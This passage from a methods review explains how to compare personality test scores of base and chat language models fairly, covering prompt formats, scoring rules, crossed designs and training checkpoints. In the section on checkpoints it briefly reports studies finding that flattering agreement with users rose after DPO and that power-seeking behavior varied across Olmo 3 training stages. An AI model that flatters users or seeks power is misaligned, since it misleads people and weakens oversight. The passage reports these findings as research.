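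The researchers tested the post-trained models only on the Dark Triad. They describe the method as similar and add three conditions: no system prompt, "You are an AI assistant", and a prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They don't specify whether the answers came from letter probabilities or written replies. The same paper's main test, which measures how often a model chooses a misaligned action, uses different prompts for base and post-trained models. The base prompts begin with a statement that the model is an AI and end with "Answer: (", while the post-trained prompts include neither. Subtracting the base models' Dark Triad scores from the post-trained models' scores would therefore be risky.

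The paper concludes that post-training removes most of the personality differences between models with different pretraining data. This conclusion doesn't depend on that subtraction, because it only requires comparing models within the same stage, where they share a prompt and a scoring rule. It could still be too strong if nearly all the post-trained models score so low that the test can no longer distinguish them.

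### One true-or-false test for both kinds of model

*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) used one completion prompt for both base and chat models. The test was the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical test of 567 statements that people mark true or false. The prompt describes a person in a few sentences, then mentions a test result in which that person judged a statement. It ends with "I answered it is", so that the model completes it with "true" or "false". Each model answered as 100 different people, with every statement in a fresh context.

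The researchers converted the raw score x on each scale to

T = 50 + 10 × (x − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of scores from 41 language models. A score of 50 is therefore average for these models, not for people.

This design gives both models the same prompt and answer format and specifies the speaker. The indirect wording is also meant to avoid the trained responses that a model may give when asked directly about its inner life. The table shows eight pairs with no added psychological description. In people, high scores on the Lie and Defensiveness scales can mean that someone is presenting themselves too favorably.

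| Pair | Depression | Anger | Lie | Defensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50 → 41 | 50 → 38 | 54 → 67 | 51 → 64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47 → 41 | 50 → 42 | 54 → 57 | 53 → 58 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 45 → 39 | 46 → 37 | 46 → 62 | 46 → 62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63 → 45 | 60 → 42 | 42 → 52 | 39 → 54 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 58 → 44 | 59 → 45 | 38 → 54 | 39 → 52 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 39 → 37 | 38 → 39 | 66 → 59 | 62 → 58 |
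| Gemma 7B | 44 → 47 | 51 → 57 | 51 → 42 | 47 → 42 |
| Falcon 7B | 48 → 59 | 53 → 62 | 54 → 38 | 48 → 36 |

In the first five pairs, the chat model looks calmer and happier but also more defensive, which would fit a tendency to make a good impression. These differences could also come from how often each model answers "true". Falcon's chat version did so 96% of the time, so the researchers judged its profile invalid, but the profile shows that a habit of answering "true" raises most of the symptom scales and lowers Lie and Defensiveness.

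The base version of Qwen2.5 72B scores within five points of Falcon's chat version on all 18 scales. Falcon's drop in depression from 58 to 44 may therefore mostly reflect a weaker tendency to answer "true". Comparing how often each model answers "true" would help settle this.

The personas add another confound, because chat models often follow them better. Vasiliuk and colleagues added descriptions of a trait at different strengths and checked whether the scores were in the right order. The order was right in 70% of comparisons for Gemma 2 9B's base model and 88% for its chat model. If a base model follows the persona less closely, its answers will depend more on other tendencies, such as favoring "true". The scores are also weak evidence of the chat model's usual character, as with the biographies in Serapio-García and colleagues' study.

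### The probability of fixed replies

A researcher can avoid answer options by measuring the probability a model assigns to a complete reply. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* does this with 104 questions that people asked chatbots, advice columns or online forums, each with five plausible replies. In earlier research, 681 people rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking and filled in a questionnaire. A reply counts as agreeable, for example, if more agreeable people tended to rate it as closer to their own thinking (a correlation of at least 0.30).

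For trait c, the score is

score(c) = average over questions of [average of log P(reply | question) over the replies that express c],

using only questions with at least one such reply. The study compares the order of the five traits by this score with their order on a questionnaire. It covers eight open models, two each from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. It names no base versions among them and makes no comparison between base and chat models.

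The two methods disagreed substantially. The average rank correlation was 0.77 between the 44-item BFI and a 10-item version, but only 0.26 between the BFI and the reply probabilities. For individual models, the correlation between the BFI and the reply probabilities ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. These individual values are very noisy, because random orders of five traits give correlations with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average is more informative, and the gap between 0.77 and 0.26 remained statistically significant when the researchers corrected for reply length.

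One possible reason is that it is obvious what questionnaire items measure. When the researchers reworded items to hide this, the models answered less consistently across items for the same trait.

Scoring fixed replies by log-probability avoids refusals, preferences for certain answer letters and answer extraction, and the base model can't change speaker partway through a reply. But the length and style of the replies affect the score. Suppose the agreeable replies have 60 tokens and the extraverted ones have 40, and a base model's average log-probability is −2.5 per token for both, so the totals are −150 and −100. Post-training makes the model better at predicting text in the style of an assistant, which raises both averages to −1.5 and the totals to −90 and −60. The gap narrows from 50 to 30, which looks like a shift toward agreeableness even though the two averages are still equal.

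Comparing the order of the traits avoids this mistake, since extraversion is ahead both times. But it can hide a real change. If post-training raised the agreeable replies by a further 20, to −70, they would still come second.

### Free text scored by a classifier

Free text is closest to how people use a chat model, and it was one of the first alternatives to multiple-choice answers. In *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022) gave models the statements from a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and collected 30 continuations per statement. After "I don't talk a lot", for example, GPT-2 described itself as more of an introvert.

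A classifier with no special training on personality then compared how well two descriptions fit each continuation, such as "This response is characterized by extraversion" and the same sentence with "introversion". The researchers converted its probability for the first description to a score from 1 to 5. This method works for base models because they don't need to understand a rating scale. It also avoids any preference a model has for certain answer letters and the need to extract a number from its reply.

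However, the continuation may just agree with the statement before it. GPT-2 followed "I am full of ideas" with text describing the speaker as very creative, as a coherent text would whoever the speaker was. Such agreement raises a trait's score if the trait has more forward-keyed than reverse-keyed statements.

Chat models may reply to the statement instead of continuing it. A base model given "I'm relaxed most of the time" will probably keep writing as the same person, but a chat model may treat the line as a user's message and answer, "That's great to hear!" The classifier would then score a self-description from the base model and encouragement of someone else from the chat model. Karra and colleagues found a median emotional stability of 2.79 for GPT-3 and 3.79 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they describe as a fine-tuned version of GPT-3. A change of speaker could account for part of that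 gap.

Reply length also affects scores. Karra and colleagues found that the classifier gave long documents scores close to 3, because they mix sentences that express different traits with sentences that express none. A chat model that writes several careful paragraphs could look more average than a base model that writes one blunt sentence. Scoring only the first sentence would make the lengths more equal and cut off a base model's text before it moves on to another speaker, but it can also change the scores. For GPT-2, the distance between first-sentence and whole-reply scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.25 for agreeableness and 0.59 for openness. GPT-3's replies were single sentences, so its scores didn't change.

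A stronger judge model would make fewer errors but could still confuse traits. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4 to classify the 120 items of a short IPIP-NEO. Without examples, it always correctly identified whether an item described a high or low level of a trait, but it named the right trait only 55% of the time (chance is 20%). A friendly reply could therefore raise a model's scores on both extraversion and agreeableness.

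A judge may also mistake polished prose for character, for example by treating a well-organized reply as conscientious or a fluent one as kind. Suppose 60% of both models' replies are really agreeable. The judge recognizes 90% of the chat model's agreeable replies and wrongly accepts 20% of the others. With the base model's rougher text, it recognizes 75% and wrongly accepts 10%. The measured shares are

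chat model: 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 62%

base model: 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 49%.

The 13-point difference comes entirely from the judge, whose error rates differ between the two models. Checking the judge against human labels for the chat model alone would not reveal this bias. It is unclear how large the bias is in real personality judgments. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* avoids free text partly because labeling open replies by trait is prone to error.

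### When the tests agree or conflict with questionnaires

*The Personality Illusion* found that chat models rated themselves as more open and agreeable, and less neurotic, than their base models did. The results for the four pairs of base and chat models tested with TRAIT agree only on agreeableness.

Agreement between two tests rules out the confounds they don't share. For example, missing ratings can't explain the rise in agreeableness on TRAIT if its multiple-choice format produces no refusals. But a base model that answers at random scores near the middle on both tests, so both could show the same false rise. This is a serious concern for Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, whose base agreeableness scores were 53.2 and 55.7. Llama 3 8B rose much less, from 71.5 to 76.6, but its rise is harder to explain by random answering because its base score was well above the middle.

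Conflict between self-ratings and scenario tests is harder to interpret. A chat model might describe itself as calm but give cautious advice that TRAIT counts as neurotic. Both results would then be correct but would measure different things. *The Personality Illusion* gives some support to this explanation, since it found that chat models' self-ratings barely predicted their behavior (see "Studies that compare base and chat models directly"). Alternatively, one of the tests may not work on language models.

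People's questionnaire scores predicted which of the fixed replies they identified with, so it seems reasonable to expect some agreement from the models too. The weak agreement in the eight models is good evidence against using their questionnaire scores to predict how they will reply to users. It doesn't show that post-training caused the mismatch, because the base models' questionnaire scores and reply probabilities might disagree just as much.

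## How to design a fair comparison

A researcher who compares a base model with its chat model may want to measure one of two things. The first is how much the score changes between the models when both get the same prompt and scoring rule. The second is how much the models differ in normal use, where the chat model is prompted through its template and the base model continues a document.

Measuring both models in the same way suits claims about training, such as "post-training made this model more agreeable", because only the model differs. For claims about what people will encounter, it is more suitable to compare the models as they are normally used, since someone choosing a help desk chatbot has little reason to care how it would complete an anonymous form.

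However, a base model has no single normal use. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) point out in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that people rarely use base models without adapting them first. The researcher therefore has to choose a document for the model to continue. A job application will produce a different score from an interview with a tired nurse, so the result applies only to the chosen document.

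The scoring rule is part of the measurement in both cases, so it should stay the same even when the prompts differ.

### Why an identical prompt can still be unfair

*Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes an "instruction-following confound" in tests of reasoning. A base model that gives a wrong answer may be unable to solve the problem, or it may have continued the text in another plausible way. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake, so a base model can follow "Answer:" with a wrong option and still be predicting text well.

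The problem appeared in a test of 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Half of the 15,200 prompts have the form "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," where it follows that Sam made dinner. In the other half, the second sentence is "Sam made dinner", which doesn't imply that Ann had lunch. Most of the models usually completed both kinds of prompt with whichever clause the second sentence hadn't repeated. If the test had included only the valid prompts, these models would have seemed to be reasoning logically.

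Personality items have no correct answers, but a base model's ratings can still be hard to interpret. A 4 may be a prediction of how the speaker would rate the item, or it may be a common number after "My rating is". Chan and colleagues recommend that research on reasoning concentrate on chat models, but a comparison between base and chat models can't follow that advice. They also warn that worked examples are an unreliable fix, because a model may copy the examples' format or their mix of answers. On a personality test, three examples rated 4, 5 and 4 could raise every score that follows.

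Identical prompts can also be unfair to the chat model. A plain completion prompt leaves out the chat template the model was trained with, and Maczan found that chat models claimed to have experiences much more often without the template.

The chat template may not work on the base model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when the prompts used chat formatting. The researchers gave the base model plain prompts instead, and they acknowledge that their comparison mixes the effect of post-training with that of the template. But many of the base models that Shapira and colleagues tested could use a template when the prompt ended partway through a structured answer. If a base model can't, the researcher can write the dialogue with ordinary labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" and give the same text to the base and chat models.

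For claims about post-training, measuring both models the same way is still the better choice, but the comparison should use more than one format. A document suits the base model and a dialogue suits the chat model, so if the chat model scores higher in both, the difference is hard to attribute to an unfair format.

### The crossed design

A crossed design tests both models with both prompt formats and both scoring methods, which makes eight combinations. Here are invented agreeableness scores for all eight:

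| Prompt and scoring | Base model | Chat model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, probability | 3.2 | 3.6 | +0.4 |
| Completion, written text | 3.3 | 3.7 | +0.4 |
| Dialogue, probability | 3.7 | 4.2 | +0.5 |
| Dialogue, written text | 3.9 | 4.4 | +0.5 |

The usual study measures only two of these cells, the base model at 3.2 and the chat model at 4.4, and reports an effect of +1.2. When both models are measured the same way, the effect is +0.4 or +0.5. The difference in normal use, with written text scored for both models, is 4.4 − 3.3 = +1.1. The usual +1.2 matches neither result because it also includes a change of scoring rule.

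The other cells make it possible to divide the 1.2 points into parts. Let Y(model, format, scoring) be the score in a cell. Adding and subtracting two intermediate cells leaves the total unchanged:

Y(chat, dialogue, text) − Y(base, completion, probability)

= [Y(chat, completion, probability) − Y(base, completion, probability)]

+ [Y(chat, completion, text) − Y(chat, completion, probability)]

+ [Y(chat, dialogue, text) − Y(chat, completion, text)].

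Each bracket changes one thing. This path changes the model first, then the scoring, then the format. Another path changes the format first, then the scoring, and the model last:

| Path | Model | Scoring | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model first | 3.6 − 3.2 = 0.4 | 3.7 − 3.6 = 0.1 | 4.4 − 3.7 = 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Model last | 4.4 − 3.9 = 0.5 | 3.9 − 3.7 = 0.2 | 3.7 − 3.2 = 0.5 | 1.2 |

The paths disagree about the model because model and format interact, which means that the size of one effect depends on the other. Post-training raises the score by 0.4 points in a document and by 0.5 in a dialogue, and the interaction is the difference:

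[Y(chat, dialogue) − Y(base, dialogue)] − [Y(chat, completion) − Y(base, completion)] = 0.1,

with either scoring method. Scoring and format interact too, since written text adds 0.1 points in a document and 0.2 in a dialogue. Without interactions, every path would give the same three numbers.

The model, the format and the scoring can be changed in six different orders. Averaging over all six gives an effect of 0.45 points for the model, 0.60 for the format and 0.15 for the scoring. However, no model was tested under conditions that would produce an effect of 0.45, so it is more informative to report the model's effect separately for each format, as +0.4 for documents and +0.5 for dialogues.

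Real interactions can be much larger. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' 2024 study compared base models trained before and after November 2023, adjusting for pretraining compute. On the ARC Challenge and HellaSwag tests, newer models had no significant advantage when the researchers scored each answer as a continuation of the question, but they did much better when the researchers listed the same answers as lettered options. On MMLU, which normally uses lettered options, the newer models' advantage disappeared when the researchers scored continuations instead.

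*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* reports a similar interaction in models trained on survey answers from two social groups in known proportions. The models exaggerated the majority's share when they answered directly, but roughly matched the training proportions when they reasoned first. The size of the training's apparent effect therefore depended on how the researchers asked the questions.

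In such cases, a single number for "the effect of post-training" would be misleading. If a cell is unusable, as with the base model that wrote gibberish, the researcher should leave it blank and say that the design can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the format for that pair.

### Controls within each cell

The crossed design removes differences between the two pipelines, but both models can still respond to features of the test unrelated to personality. If they respond to those features differently, the apparent effect will include that difference.

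Option order is one such feature. Kreutner and colleagues report that all nine chat models in their earlier experiments favored an answer more when it came last than when it came first. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer over 20 times as often when it came last. Five options have 120 possible orders, and log-probability scoring makes it practical to test them all because each order needs only one pass through the model. With written replies, testing only the five rotations of the scale and their reversals takes less computation. The researcher should also report results for the normal and reversed orders separately, since only those two keep the scale in sequence.

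The questionnaire should have equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so that a tendency to agree cancels out of the trait score. Separate averages for the two kinds of item show whether that tendency differs between the base and chat models.

A fair comparison needs several speakers and wordings, because any one prompt may happen to suit one model. The researcher should combine each speaker with each wording instead of varying them one at a time. Schwager and colleagues found that much of the variation in the answers they collected came from interactions between prompt components. The arrangement of the questionnaire can also suit one model better than another. When Kreutner and colleagues simulated survey respondents, Phi-4-mini matched the distribution of human answers best with all items in one conversation, while Gemma 3 4B did best with a fresh context for each item.

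Both models should get the same set of wordings, and the researcher should subtract their scores within each wording before averaging. Suppose each model's score varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the two models' scores correlate at 0.8. With the same wordings, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

√(0.3² + 0.3² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.19.

With unrelated wordings for each model, it would be 0.42. The range of differences across wordings also shows whether the effect changes direction depending on the prompt.

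Researchers should report the option mass (the total probability a model gives to the allowed answers) and the share of non-answers for each cell of the comparison, because these determine how far missing ratings could move the score. An average over all the cells could hide the fact that a base model rarely gives a rating in dialogue.

### Control items with known answers

Control items test whether a model can use the rating scale at all. Kauf and colleagues used plausible and implausible sentences for this. In a personality test, a good control item gives the model a description of a person and has the model rate that person. For example, after reading that Maria has missed every deadline this year, the model should give "is a reliable worker" a low rating.

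Chan and colleagues' experiment shows why the control items should come in pairs that look alike but need opposite answers. A model might rate "is reliable" highly after "Maria is reliable" only because the word appears twice. Pairing that item with one that says "Everyone in the office is reliable except Maria" would reveal this. These items should use the same format, option labels and scoring as the personality items, and the researcher should run them in all eight cells.

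These pairs also show how much of the scale a model uses. Suppose a base model rates people whose description fits the item 0.5 points higher on average than people whose description contradicts it, and for the chat model this gap is 2.5 points. The base model rates its own agreeableness 3.1 and the chat model rates its own 3.5. Each self-rating is above the midpoint of 3 by a fifth of that model's gap (0.1 / 0.5 and 0.5 / 2.5). The 0.4-point difference between the self-ratings could therefore come entirely from the chat model's wider use of the scale.

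Dividing by the range is only a rough check. If the base model's range were 0.3 or 0.7 instead of 0.5, its result would be 0.33 or 0.14 instead of 0.20. When the range is this small, it is safer to conclude that the base model can't do the test in that format. The researcher should set the minimum range before looking at the personality scores, to avoid the temptation to drop cells that give an unwelcome result.

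### Pairs of models as the unit of analysis

A study needs many items and prompts to support a claim about one model, such as Llama 3 8B, and many pairs of base and chat models to support a claim about post-training in general. *The Personality Illusion* has only six pairs, and its 27 outputs per item can't make up for that.

Suppose the true effect varies between pairs with a standard deviation of τ, and each output adds noise with a standard deviation of σ to a pair's measured difference. With G pairs and n outputs per pair, the standard error of the average effect is

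√(τ² / G + σ² / (G × n)).

More outputs shrink only the second part. With τ = 0.3 and σ = 0.6, the results are:

| Pairs | Outputs per pair | Standard error | 95% interval around the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27 | 0.131 | ± 0.34 |
| 6 | 270 | 0.123 | ± 0.32 |
| 12 | 27 | 0.093 | ± 0.20 |

Ten times as many outputs barely help, while twice as many pairs reduce the interval by about 40%.

The regression in *The Personality Illusion* includes a separate baseline for each model to account for repeated measurements. But it assumes that each trait's relation to post-training is the same in every pair of models, so it doesn't estimate how much that relation varies between pairs.

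Even six pairs may provide fewer than six independent results, because two are Llama models and two are Qwen models. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so their results are likely to be similar. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues grouped models by family when they calculated statistical significance in their 2024 study, and personality researchers could do the same. This correction is unreliable with only four families, though, so describing each pair may be better than estimating an average.

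A study can at least state what its units are. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), which tests how models judge evidence, generated 20 replies from each of eight task templates. It states that the 40 replies rated in each condition are repeated outputs from those templates, not 40 independent tasks.

### Checkpoints from open training pipelines

A few developers release a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, released checkpoints of its Olmo 3 models from pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning. Researchers can compare these checkpoints to find the stage at which a personality score changes.

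Every checkpoint from SFT onward can use the same chat template and scoring rule, so only the step from the base model to SFT needs the full crossed design. Many studies still confound that step. For example, *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), which measures the variety of replies in four OLMo 2 7B checkpoints, gave the base model plain prompts and the other three their chat template. Any difference it finds between the base model and SFT may therefore come partly from the change in prompt format, which doesn't affect its comparison of SFT with DPO.

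The change from the base model to SFT is often the largest, even when the test stays the same. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used one procedure on the same four stages of OLMo 2 7B. Recall failures fell from 194 in 400 for the base model to 58 after SFT, then to 49 and 48 after the next two stages. SFT teaches a model to respond to requests, so some of this drop may come from better handling of the task format.

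Different traits seem to change at different stages:

- **Values:** *Value Drifts* (2025) finds that SFT largely determines the positions a model takes, and that preference optimization with widely used data barely moves them.
- **Agreement with the user:** In Olmo 3 7B, the rate of flattering agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested four open pipelines and found that post-training raised agreement with the user's stated opinion in all of them. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the sharpest rise also came at DPO, from 19 to 42 points.
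- **Risky choices:** *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found no systematic effect of DPO or reinforcement learning on how Olmo 3 models choose between gambles.

None of these studies used a Big Five questionnaire, and they don't justify assuming that agreeableness changes at any particular stage. But their results on agreement are a good reason to check for response bias at the DPO stage.

Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can hide changes in between. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) evaluated checkpoints of Olmo 3 on 76 tasks that test for behavior such as seeking power or resources as a means to other goals. The rate of such behavior was 25% after SFT, 38% after DPO, 46% partway through reinforcement learning and 12% at the final checkpoint. A researcher with just the SFT and final models would report a fall of 13 points and miss the earlier rise of 21 points.

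The order of the checkpoints isn't always obvious either. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) explains that all Olmo 3 models first go through SFT on examples with written reasoning. The Instruct models then go through a second round on ordinary replies. The difference in score between the base model and the Instruct SFT checkpoint therefore reflects both rounds of training.

A checkpoint also carries over the effects of every earlier training stage. To separate these effects, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* compares models trained along five paths, including SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO. Models exaggerated the majority opinion least when reinforcement learning came last, after DPO, and still exaggerated it strongly when DPO came last. A released pipeline follows only one order, so its DPO checkpoint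 shows what DPO did to that particular SFT model.

Each pipeline also counts as one case. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its developers ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. Another run could have produced a somewhat different personality score, and the released checkpoints aren't enough to measure that difference.

Researchers can get around this by doing the post-training themselves. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which studies how to give models particular beliefs, started from Qwen3-14B Base and used its own mix of 200,000 instruction examples. It did not use the official chat model because the researchers couldn't replicate that model's training. Doing the post-training themselves lets researchers repeat a stage or change one ingredient, but the results may not apply to commercial chat models, which have far more extensive post-training.

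### Base models that have already seen instructions

Recent models labelled "base" have often been trained on more than ordinary text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) note that the developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP Neo included instruction data in pretraining. Other developers rewrote documents as questions and answers, or chose data by how much it improved test scores.

The study uses 56 base models to estimate how much this matters. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, which included about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the gap was no longer significant. Most of the newer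 models' advantage therefore seems to have come from practice with this kind of task.

The practice has since become a regular stage of training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes midtraining as a phase between pretraining and post-training that uses more specialized data, often including text formatted as instructions. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), recent coding models such as GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next went through midtraining on hundreds of billions of tokens, including records of AI agents at work. *FineInstructions* (2026) pretrains small models on instructions and answers instead of ordinary documents.

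Rated questions in a base model's training data affect personality comparisons in two opposite ways. A base model that has seen many of them will handle a questionnaire better, so near-random answers create fewer false effects. But it may also answer somewhat like an assistant already, so the baseline includes some of what post-training would once have changed. If agreeableness rises by 0.8 points from base to chat model in an older pair and by 0.3 in a newer one, the newer post-training isn't necessarily weaker.

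*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) shows that a change can happen before post-training starts. In the study, Olmo 3 7B checkpoints rated imagined emotional situations on 17 scales, such as how pleasant the situation was. The largest change in how sharply the ratings separated emotions appeared after midtraining, and the different kinds of post-training made little further difference. Comparing the chat model with the finished base model would miss that change, while comparing it with a checkpoint from before midtraining would wrongly attribute the change to post-training. The models did become more decisive about their ratings after post-training, so a study that measured only the spread of answers would have reached a different conclusion.

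Fine-tuning both models on the same data before the test, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, could also help. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* compares base models this way too, because simpler measurements didn't reliably predict their performance after post-training. For personality tests, the fine-tuning examples would have to teach the rating format without teaching a character. They could, for example, rate the size of animals from 1 to 5.

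Fine-tuning the models to practice with the scale is itself a form of post-training, so the base model is no longer the one the researcher set out to measure. *Value Drifts* suggests that even this early stage of post-training can set a model's opinions. The procedure is therefore best used as an extra condition. If the apparent effect shrinks after both models have practiced with the scale, unfamiliarity with the scale probably caused some of it, provided that the practice didn't change how the models answer questions about character.

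### What closed models do not allow

Companies have never released the base models behind many of their commercial chat models. The apparent effect of post-training is the difference between the chat model's score and the base model's, so no prompt or statistical method can recover it without the base model. An open base model from another developer is no substitute, because its pretraining also differs. *The Personality Illusion* tests GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on behavioral tasks but leaves them out of its comparison of base and chat models for this reason or a similar one. Comparing two versions of a closed chat model measures the difference between two products, which may not share a base model.

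If the company also withholds token probabilities, the researcher can estimate them from repeated replies. With 100 replies, the estimate for an option with a true probability of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Rare options are harder to measure, since an option with a probability of 1% is absent from all 100 replies about 37% of the time. The share of replies without a rating can stand in for the probability that falls outside the answer options, but it doesn't measure how close the model came to refusing when it did give a rating. Schwager and colleagues studied only open models because they needed full answer distributions.

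Many companies also apply the chat template automatically, which rules out plain completion prompts. Researchers may therefore be able to test a closed chat model in only one of the eight cells, dialogue with written text. That cell shows how the model answers a questionnaire in normal use, but not what post-training contributed.

### Reporting checklist

- **Quantity:** whether the result is a change under identical measurement or a difference in normal use, and which document stands for the base model's normal use.
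- **Models:** exact checkpoints, model families, the number of pairs, and any known instruction data or midtraining in the base model.
- **Prompts:** full text for both models, including the template, system prompt, examples, prefilled words and number of items in context.
- **Scoring:** the rule for each cell, including temperature, handling of token variants and any extraction program, with its accuracy for each model.
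- **Cells:** the score in every combination of model, format and scoring, with unusable cells left blank.
- **Missing answers:** option mass and the share of non-answers in each cell, and how the score treats them.
- **Response habits:** results by option order, and separate averages for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.
- **Control items:** each model's range on items with known answers, and the minimum set in advance.
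- **Variation:** the difference for each pair and each wording in scale points, with uncertainty calculated over pairs for any general claim.
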